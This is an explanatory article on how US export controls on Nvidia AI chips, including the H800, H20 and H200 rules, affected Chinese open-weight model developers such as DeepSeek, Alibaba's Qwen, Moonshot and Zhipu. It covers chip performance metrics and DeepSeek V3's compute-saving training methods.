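# How US Chip Export Controls Affected Chinese Developers of Open-Weight AI Models

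## What the United States restricted, and why it matters for building AI models

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. These export controls require companies to get a government licence before supplying listed goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. They mostly affect data-centre processors from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips.

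Many of the Chinese companies affected by these rules build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A large language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it, compress it or train it further on their own data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and let people use those models only over the internet.

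Four Chinese developers of open-weight models matter most here. One is DeepSeek, a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded the fund in 2015 and launched DeepSeek in 2023. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips by mid-2022, a few months before the first controls. Only four other companies in China had that many, all of them big technology firms.

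Qwen is the name of a model family from Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, and of the team that builds it. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5 generation in 2024 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). Its cloud business also sells computing time to other companies, so Alibaba's researchers and paying customers share the same chips.

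Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, has no cloud business and rents its computing power. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of research at Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Both companies used to mix open and closed releases and have since moved towards open ones.

Jin and colleagues suspect that the controls encouraged this openness. They counted how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around major US policy events. Weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects with Chinese ties and by 0.012 for American ones. The timing fits their explanation, but both governments had been promoting open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, and ChatGPT set off a worldwide rush into language models in the same years. The comparison can't separate the effect of the controls from these other influences.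 It does seem clear that open weights suit a lab that is short of chips, because other companies can run the model for users on their own hardware.

### What developers need the chips for

Compute is the computing power available to a developer, measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Developers use it for pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users, and the chip property that limits speed varies among these uses.

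Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the largest. The model processes a huge body of text split into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Nearly all of this work is multiplying large tables of numbers, so the first limit is how fast the chips do arithmetic. The second is interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which chips exchange data. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers spread it across thousands, which must exchange partial results at every step before continuing.

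Suppose a training step takes one second, with 0.8 seconds spent on calculation and 0.2 seconds on exchanging data between chips. If the links between chips run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900, the exchange takes 0.45 seconds and the whole step takes 1.25. The cluster's output falls by a fifth, even though each chip calculates as fast as before. Engineers can avoid part of the loss by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, but this takes a lot of difficult programming.

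Serving, or inference, means running the finished model to answer users. For each token it generates, the chip reads every active weight from its memory and does a little arithmetic with it. Speed is therefore often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads its own memory. For example, a chip that reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, running a model with 70 gigabytes of active weights, can generate at most 48 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

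Serving many users together is more efficient because the chip can read the weights once to produce a token for each of them. But it also keeps a running record of every conversation in memory, so memory size limits how many users can share it. Many developers now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token needs only a small part of the weights, so the chip does less reading and arithmetic. Arithmetic speed matters more for processing a long question than for writing the answer, because the model handles the question in large blocks.

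Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing software. A program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is limited by memory bandwidth, as serving is. Updating the weights is more like pretraining and needs fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. How chip time divides between the two steps depends on the task. When a single attempt runs to tens of thousands of tokens, most of the time can go into generating attempts, so a chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory is quite useful.

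Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years. The US rules on the sale of finished chips set limits based on arithmetic and, for one year, interconnect, but not on memory bandwidth, which turned out to matter a good deal.

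### How BIS measures a chip

The measure at the centre of the rules is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for the calculation D = A × B + C, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations on their data sheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

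Multiplying a manufacturer's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length of those operations gives a chip's TPP, because the figure already includes the factor of 2. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip when the controls began, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia later made for China, performs about 148 trillion, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or about 2,370. Both chips perform twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so their TPP is the same at either length.

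Nvidia's marketing figures are sometimes twice as high as the ones BIS uses. Its chips can skip part of the work when half the numbers in a table are zero, and the higher figures include that speedup. BIS doesn't count it.

### The October 2022 rule and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first rule on 7 October 2022, and the part on chips took effect two weeks later. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China if the chip scored at least 4,800 on the measure that BIS later named TPP and had a total transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second over all its connections except those to its memory. BIS would judge most applications under a presumption of denial, which made the licence requirement close to a ban.

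The A100 narrowly met both thresholds, at 600 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 5,000, and the H100 far exceeded them. BIS justified the rule by citing China's military modernisation, including weapons design, and the use of AI for surveillance. The rule also restricted machines for making advanced chips, and it covered certain products made outside the United States with American technology or software. Covering foreign-made products closed an obvious gap, because TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

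The rule had another gap, because a chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits. Unnamed government sources cited by CSIS said officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to develop a new chip that stayed under one of the two limits.

Nvidia needed far less time than that. Chip makers build spare circuits and small electrical fuses into their products so that they can switch off defective parts and sell the rest. According to industry sources, also unnamed, Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links to other chips but left their arithmetic unchanged. The H800, a similar modification of the H100, took some minor re-engineering. Its links to other chips ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900, which left room under the limit for the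 ordinary connection to the host computer. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, but that matters for scientific simulation and hardly at all for language models.

The H800 had the same TPP as the H100. It was worse for large training runs, to a degree that depended on how well engineers could work around the slow links between chips, but about as good for serving a model that fit on one chip. CSIS cites reporting by the news site The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale chip smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale.

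Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the year ending 31 October 2023. That total includes chips with little use in AI, so it is only an upper bound on Nvidia's sales through the loophole. Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended, but the government took another ten months to correct it.

### The October 2023 rule and the H20

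The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a revised rule on 17 October 2023. It said it had learned that chips just outside the first rule's limits could train AI models nearly as well as restricted chips. The new rule dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, including the H800, now needed a licence regardless of its interconnect speed. The rule applied to new sales, so Chinese data centres kept the H800s they already had.

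With one line gone, BIS had to think about the next workaround, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips. So it added a second measure, performance density: TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. (Only silicon made with modern, non-flat transistors counts.) A small chip that packs a lot of arithmetic into its area has a high density even if its TPP is modest. For data-centre chips, the 2023 rule combined the two measures like this:

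- A chip needed a licence, with a presumption of denial for China, at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- A weaker chip needed advance notice to BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. This band covered a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.
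- Chips below these limits could go to China without either.

The H20 narrowly fits into the last group. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same 814-square-millimetre piece of silicon as the H100 with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off, so its density is 2,370 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The H100's density is above 19.

Nvidia had no reason to reduce any capability the rule didn't measure. The H20 matches the H100's interconnect speed and has more, faster memory. It is poor for pretraining because it does arithmetic at only 15 percent of the H100's speed. But it can come close to an H100, and sometimes beat it, at generating answers for users or attempts in reinforcement learning.

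The 2023 rule also targeted ways around the controls. It required any company headquartered in China to get a licence for the restricted chips wherever it bought them, which closed off purchases through foreign subsidiaries. BIS put two Chinese developers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, on the Entity List, a US list of organisations to which nobody may supply controlled goods without a licence. BIS had also seen reports of Chinese companies using restricted chips in data centres abroad. It asked cloud providers and others for comments on this but did not restrict renting such chips, which remained legal for three more years.

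The table compares the H100 and its Chinese versions with two later Nvidia chips, the H200 (an H100 with better memory) and the B300 (from the newer Blackwell generation). The interconnect and memory columns give rated peak figures for the version of each chip used in large servers.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Lawful sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
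| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 | Never |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 | From its launch until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 | Without a licence until April 2025, afterwards only with one |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 | Only with a licence, after the approval of December 2025 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 1,800 | 270 | about 8 | Not approved |

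Del Sozzo and colleagues used TPP to estimate how far the rules held China back. The B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the strongest chip that could be exported under the tightened rules. The ratio would have been 3.54 if the 2022 rule had stayed in force, and it returned to 3.54 when the United States approved the H200 for export. Per dollar, the B300 provides 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200.

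The 23.6 ratio is accurate, but it is a misleading summary of what a Chinese lab lost. The B300 reaches its full TPP with 4-bit arithmetic, and its lead over the H20 is smaller at 16 bits. It has only about twice the H20's memory bandwidth. A lab pretraining a very large model lost most of what a modern chip offers, while a lab mainly serving a finished model lost much less. A lab's total compute also depends on how many chips it can buy, rent or keep from earlier years.

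Policy after 2023 moved in both directions. BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips depend on, in 2024, which mattered mostly for Chinese chip makers. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for AI chips that covered the whole world. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, though not a straight one. The main steps from then on were these:

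- **April 2025:** The US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.
- **May 2025:** BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **July 2025:** The government reversed itself on the H20 and said it would grant licences.
- **December 2025:** The government approved the H200 for selected customers, in return for 25 percent of the sales.
- **May 2026:** BIS issued guidance on the supply of chips to Chinese firms abroad.
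- **19 November 2026:** A new rule required a licence for chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s.

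## DeepSeek V3 and R1: training on the weakened H800

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, a version of V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning, on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia had lost more than $600 billion in market value in a single day. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. The two models are therefore evidence about the first, looser version of the export controls, although CSIS recounts that many commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed.

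### High-Flyer's stockpile

DeepSeek also had access to chips acquired before any US controls. Liang Wenfeng said in a May 2023 interview with the Chinese business outlet Waves that DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned 100 AI chips in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. Yu Lili (2023) reports in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the fund spent about 200 million yuan on its first supercomputer, Fire-Flyer 1, and 1 billion yuan on Fire-Flyer 2, which it equipped with about 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, a year before the first US rule.

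Liang told Yu that a few cards would have been enough for purely quantitative investing, and attributed the purchase to curiosity about what AI could do. Liang said it was clear after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power. Liang did not describe any plan to buy chips before an embargo.

According to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024), High-Flyer's engineers built the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster with the plug-in version of the A100 and gave each eight-chip server one network card, instead of the nine in Nvidia's standard server. In matrix multiplication, each chip reached about 83 percent of the speed of a chip in Nvidia's server, at 60 percent of the price per server. The cluster needed 122 network switches instead of 1,320 and cost about half as much as the standard design. To make up for the slow connections, the engineers wrote software that let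 chips exchange results while they kept calculating. They did this to save money, before any US rule forced them to work around slow links.

The stockpile also had a higher combined TPP than the cluster that trained V3. At about 5,000 each, 10,000 A100s total about 50 million, while the 2,048 H800s in V3's cluster total about 32 million. The H800s were newer and much better connected, which matters more for one very large training run, but DeepSeek could use the older chips for other work in the meantime.

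### What the $5.576 million covers

DeepSeek gives the computing bill for V3 in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The unit is the GPU-hour, one chip working for one hour (GPU, for graphics processing unit, is the usual name for Nvidia's AI chips). Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2,664,000 GPU-hours. Training the model to handle longer documents took 119,000 more, and post-training, the final stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2,788,000, from which the two famous figures follow:

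2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours ≈ 57 days

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 is an assumed hourly rental price for an H800, so the dollar figure estimates what it would have cost to rent the chips for the run.

DeepSeek's numbers fit together, though some people suspected it had hidden a much larger run. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on V3's hardware, reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations for 14.8 trillion tokens. It also reports a measured speed of 385 trillion operations per second for each chip during training. At that speed, the run would take about 2.67 million GPU-hours, almost exactly the pretraining figure. The measured speed is 39 percent of the chip's rated 16-bit peak, so the account doesn't depend on implausibly efficient chips. All of these numbers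 come from DeepSeek, whose engineers wrote both papers (Liang co-wrote the second), so the check shows consistency but is not an outside audit.

DeepSeek said explicitly that its total excluded all earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The total also excludes the reinforcement learning that produced R1. It does include post-training, although CSIS lists that among the omissions. The machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by CSIS, thinks the final run's GPU-hours are useful for judging efficiency but misleading as the cost of a model. That seems right, because a lab also has to pay for the experiments that show which final run is worth doing.

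The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers and held 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including 10,000 H800s, in addition to their A100s. Nobody has confirmed the estimate, but if it is right, V3's final run used about a fifth of those H800s for two months.

### Methods that save compute on any chip

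V3's engineers combined several methods, only some of which addressed the H800's weak point. Three of the most important would save compute for any lab.

The first is the mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters are used for any one token. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 each have 257 small networks called experts, which hold most of the layer's parameters. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the best eight. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token.

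A mixture-of-experts model loses much of this advantage if the router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the chips that hold them fall behind while the others sit idle. Earlier developers added a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. The router picks the eight experts with the highest sum of score and bonus, and after every training step the program lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bonus affects only which experts are chosen, and the weight given to each expert's output still depends on its score alone.

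Latent attention saves memory by shrinking the running record that a model keeps of each conversation. V3 compresses the record to 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, that comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes up 7 of the H800's 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 52. DeepSeek introduced the method in May 2024 with V2, its previous model. Liang said that it began with a young researcher who was studying how attention designs had evolved, and that a team then needed months to make it work. The method mainly helps with serving users and generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

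The third method is training with 8-bit numbers. An H800, like an H100, does twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, and 8-bit numbers take half the memory. According to Zhao and colleagues, no developer of a large open model had trained with them before. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, so when a whole table shares one scale, a single unusually large entry makes the others less precise. DeepSeek's engineers therefore gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using runs of 128 for the intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for the weights.

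DeepSeek's engineers found that when the H800 adds up 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2 percent. The training program therefore moves the running total into a 32-bit register after every 128 products. The engineers kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention calculations, at higher precision. They first tried the scheme on two smaller models, where the prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

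The rounding problem affects all of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including the H100, so an American lab that wanted to train in 8 bits on H100s would have had to solve it too.

### Methods that work around slow links

The mixture-of-experts design reduces computation but requires more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the 256 selectable experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers, with four experts on each chip. In each of these layers, every token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. In V3's training, this communication took about as long as the computation, so chips that did one after the other would have been idle about half the time.

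The traffic runs over two kinds of link. Inside a server, Nvidia's NVLink connects the eight chips. On the H800, NVLink carries 400 gigabytes per second in total, or 200 each way, of which about 160 is achievable. On the H100, it carries 450 each way. Between servers, data travels over InfiniBand, a type of fast network, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip, or about 40 in practice. Nvidia slowed only the links inside the server when it made the H800.

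DeepSeek's engineers planned the path of each token's data to suit these speeds:

1. The router chooses a token's eight experts from at most four of the eight servers.
2. The sending chip converts the token's data to 8-bit numbers, which halves the volume, and sends one copy over InfiniBand to each chosen server.
3. A chip in that server forwards the copy over NVLink to the chips that hold the experts.
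4. The experts' results return by the same route at 16 bits, and chips along the way add them together so that less data has to cross the network.

Without the limit, a token's eight experts could be on eight different servers, and the token might have to cross the slow network eight times instead of at most four. NVLink is about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand in this cluster, so a chip can send copies of a token to about three experts while the next token arrives, and the forwarding adds almost no delay.

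The standard communication software couldn't move data between chips efficiently enough, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own, partly in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia chips. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800, about 15 percent, for moving data, which left those units unavailable for training calculations. In both of its papers, DeepSeek asks chip makers for separate hardware to do this job.

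To reduce the remaining waiting time, the engineers developed DualPipe, a schedule that overlaps communication with calculation. Each batch of training text goes through a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. DualPipe divides each pass into pieces (attention, sending data to the experts, the experts' calculation, and collecting the results) and pairs one batch's forward pass with another's backward pass, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while sending data for the other. It also feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends at once, which shortens the idle periods at the start and finish. DeepSeek reports that nearly all the communication between experts takes place during calculation.

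DeepSeek also trained without tensor parallelism, a technique many developers use to split the multiplication within a single layer across several chips. The technique requires the chips to exchange partial results constantly over NVLink, which was too slow on the H800. DeepSeek saved memory in other ways so that the model would still fit, and continued to use tensor parallelism for serving.

DeepSeek's clearest response to the H800's reduced NVLink bandwidth was to avoid tensor parallelism. Its other choices are harder to attribute to the chip. The four-server limit and the overlapping schedule mostly deal with traffic between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed, and they would also help on a cluster of H100s. Zhao and colleagues write that each server got eight fast InfiniBand cards to compensate for the reduced NVLink, but Nvidia's standard A100 server already had nine cards of an older,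 slower type. High-Flyer's engineers had already been overlapping communication with calculation on the A100s, which bears on the later argument over whether scarcity caused DeepSeek's efficiency.

V3's design fits the H800 closely. The industry analyst Ben Thompson considers this strong evidence for DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s, since it would have had little reason to design the model this way for H100s. CSIS agrees that V3 could have been trained entirely on H800s, but points out that DeepSeek could still have owned other chips. Disclosing any use of H100s would have meant admitting to having chips that Nvidia could never lawfully sell to China.

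### How much the chip held DeepSeek back

The H800 was still close to the best chip available anywhere at the time. Zhao and colleagues list no cuts except to NVLink bandwidth and 64-bit arithmetic speed, and their measurements imply that it matched the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek lost some speed to the slower NVLink connections and spent a lot of engineering time recovering most of it.

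The number of chips may have mattered more than their quality. DeepSeek designed V3's network to connect up to 16,384 chips, eight times as many as it trained on. Zhao and colleagues write that it installed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't specify which policies, but they probably mean the US controls, because DeepSeek could no longer lawfully buy H800s after October 2023. The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November, and Nvidia was hurrying to deliver some of its 2024 orders to Chinese customers before then, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2023). But on 24 October Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the rule to the H800 and several other chips with immediate effect.

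In January 2026, John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), offered another explanation for DeepSeek's success with the H800. He wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek train efficiently on the chip (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). He quoted Nvidia records that referred to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" and gave the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours.

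The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which had been public since December 2024, contains both phrases word for word, so Nvidia employees may have been quoting it to each other. The two quotations are therefore weak evidence that Nvidia's help produced V3's efficiency. The committee has other records, however, and Nvidia could well have given DeepSeek technical support, as it does for many customers. By Moolenaar's own account, DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and looked like an ordinary commercial customer.

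### Liang on the embargo

Liang gave a second interview to Waves in July 2024, nine months after sales of the H800 to China had ended and five months before DeepSeek released V3. Asked about fundraising, Liang said there were no short-term plans. In ChinaTalk's annotated translation, *Deepseek*, Liang says that money has "never been the problem" and points instead to "bans on shipments of advanced chips". The China Academy's version, reprinted in MR Online's *Interview with Deepseek Founder* (2025), similarly has "it's the embargo on high-end chips".

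"Never" is a slight exaggeration. In the 2023 interview, Liang had described approaching venture capital firms, which were reluctant to fund research without quick commercial returns. High-Flyer provided the money instead.

The 2024 interview is also the source of a much-repeated estimate that Chinese labs needed four times the resources of the best foreign ones. The difference between the translations matters a little more here, because ChinaTalk's version sounds more tentative and refers specifically to compute. In it, Liang says there "might" be a twofold gap in model structure and training dynamics and "may also" be a twofold gap in data efficiency, which together would require four times the computing power. In the version on MR Online, Chinese models "likely" need twice the compute, data efficiency is "half as effective", with no hedge, and the total is four times "the resources".

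Liang doesn't blame the chips in either version. The interviewer had asked why DeepSeek worked on the structure of its models when most Chinese companies copied Meta's Llama, and Liang replied that Llama's design was about two generations behind the best. The fourfold gap was in methods, so a Chinese lab would get a weaker model from the same chips. DeepSeek used latent attention and its mixture-of-experts design to try to close that gap. CSIS reports Liang as saying that US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power, and it treats this as the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s. If CSIS is referring to this passage, it has misread it. A penalty that large would also be hard to reconcile with V3, which DeepSeek's engineers trained at 39 percent of the H800's peak speed, since that peak is the same as the H100's.

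A lab that needs four times the compute for the same result suffers more from a limit on chips than one with better methods. Liang also said in 2024 that DeepSeek's researchers could use the training cluster whenever they had an idea, with no approval and no cap. That access was probably enough for small experiments, but DeepSeek could still have been unable to assemble the much larger cluster that a bigger model would need.

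Liang made the same point again in July 2026, when DeepSeek was raising money from outside investors. He told them that the biggest gap with the United States was in computing resources, according to meeting minutes seen by the Chinese news outlet Yicai and reported by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

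## The H20 and H200: chips allowed, banned and then refused

The United States ended sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. After that, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy, and they bought it in large numbers until April 2025. Since then, Washington, Beijing or both have restricted almost every sale of the H20 and of the much stronger H200.

### Why the H20 suited serving

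The H20 does arithmetic at about a seventh of the H100's speed, but its memory is larger and about 20 percent faster. How much the slower arithmetic affects performance depends on the task.

If a model has 70 billion active weights stored as 8-bit numbers, they fill 70 gigabytes. To generate one token, the chip reads all the weights and does one multiplication and one addition with each, a total of 140 billion operations. The H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and only half a millisecond for the arithmetic. An H100 does the arithmetic faster but takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights. For a single user, the H20 therefore generates up to 57 tokens per second and the H100 up to 48.

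The H20's larger memory also lets it serve more users at once. If the running record of each conversation takes up 2 gigabytes, an H20 has room for 13 conversations alongside the model's weights, while an H100 has room for 5. Each user gets about 42 tokens per second on either chip, because both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read through their full memory.

The H20 does much worse when the work is mostly arithmetic. Processing a question of 10,000 tokens takes about 1,400 trillion operations, or at least 4.7 seconds on an H20 and 0.7 seconds on an H100. A pretraining job that takes an H100 a day would take an H20 nearly a week.

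These are best-case figures based on the chips' rated speeds. Large providers spread a model over many chips and answer hundreds of users at once, which makes arithmetic speed matter more and shrinks the H20's advantage.

### Heavy buying, then a ban

Nvidia's first financial quarter of 2025 began on 27 January, a week after DeepSeek released R1, when Chinese cloud companies were rushing to offer the model to their customers. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, about 12 percent of its data-centre revenue, before the US government stepped in (Nvidia, 2025). It could not ship another $2.5 billion worth, according to a passage from the same results quoted by the financial site TipRanks. The sold and unshipped H20s together came to $7.1 billion in one quarter, compared with more than $9 billion for all of Nvidia's sales to China in the year to October 2023.

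On 9 April 2025, the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to an Nvidia regulatory filing quoted by TipRanks. Unlike the published rules, it covered the feature that made the H20 good at serving models.

The government's stated reason had more to do with training. It cited the risk that someone would use the chips in a supercomputer in China. One group claimed that Tencent had already put H20s in a facility used to train a large model, "very likely in breach" of an older US rule on supercomputers. The group thought DeepSeek's V3 cluster probably broke the same rule, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story from April 2025. These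 are accusations, but the one about Tencent is technically plausible. The H20 has the same interconnect speed as the H100, so a rich company can make up for slow arithmetic by linking more chips.

Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20s it had made or ordered, but it ended up writing off $4.5 billion. In the next quarter, it sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China, its finance chief told investors on a call transcribed by AlphaStreet.

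### The reports about DeepSeek's next model

Many Chinese users of open-weight models rely on cloud companies with the chips to run them. The Information reported in June 2025, citing anonymous employees of Chinese cloud companies, that most cloud customers using R1 ran it on H20s. The employees feared that if its successor, which the press called R2, proved popular, demand would exceed their supply of Nvidia chips.

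According to two people with knowledge of the matter cited in this report, DeepSeek's next model was delayed because Liang, the company's founder, wasn't yet satisfied with its performance. People often cite the report as evidence that the H20 ban caused the delay, but the cloud employees were predicting that a new model would spread slowly after its release. Slow adoption would still hurt an open-weight lab by limiting its number of users, though it wouldn't make the model worse. A lack of chips could also have slowed DeepSeek's work on the model, but the published account of the report contains no evidence of that.

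### Licences that brought in $60 million

In July 2025 the US government said it would license the H20 after all. It granted the first licences in August, and expected 15 percent of the revenue in return. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not written this requirement into a regulation. Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter, but thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if the "geopolitical issues" went away.

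China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July over claims that the H20 contained security flaws, which Nvidia denied, and Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia earned only about $60 million under the August licences, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report for the year to January 2026. That is at most 3 percent of what it had thought it could earn in a single quarter.

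The $2 billion to $5 billion was Nvidia's own estimate, and the company had reason to be optimistic about a market it was lobbying to keep. Even so, the shortfall is so large that Beijing's opposition probably explains most of it. The American ban affected sales earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that in the quarter to July 2025, when Nvidia couldn't sell any H20s to China, its sales to customers billed there fell to $2.8 billion from $3.7 billion a year before. That total includes products other than AI chips.

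### The January 2026 rule for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has faster memory than the H20 and nearly seven times its TPP, so it is good for both training and serving models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States, under these conditions:

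- **Performance:** The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has about 15,800 and 4,800.
- **Volume:** Exports of a chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, can't exceed half of what American users have received since the chip came out. If 800,000 H200s had gone to users in the United States, China could get 400,000.
- **Supply at home:** The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers need.
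- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check the chips there before each shipment. It can test a sample from each batch.
- **Customer checks:** The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens users, so that military and blacklisted organisations can't get access, even remotely. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places.

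The testing requirement also made it possible to collect the 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries. An H200 therefore has to enter the United States before it can go to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips that take this route. Nvidia (2026) told shareholders in August that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

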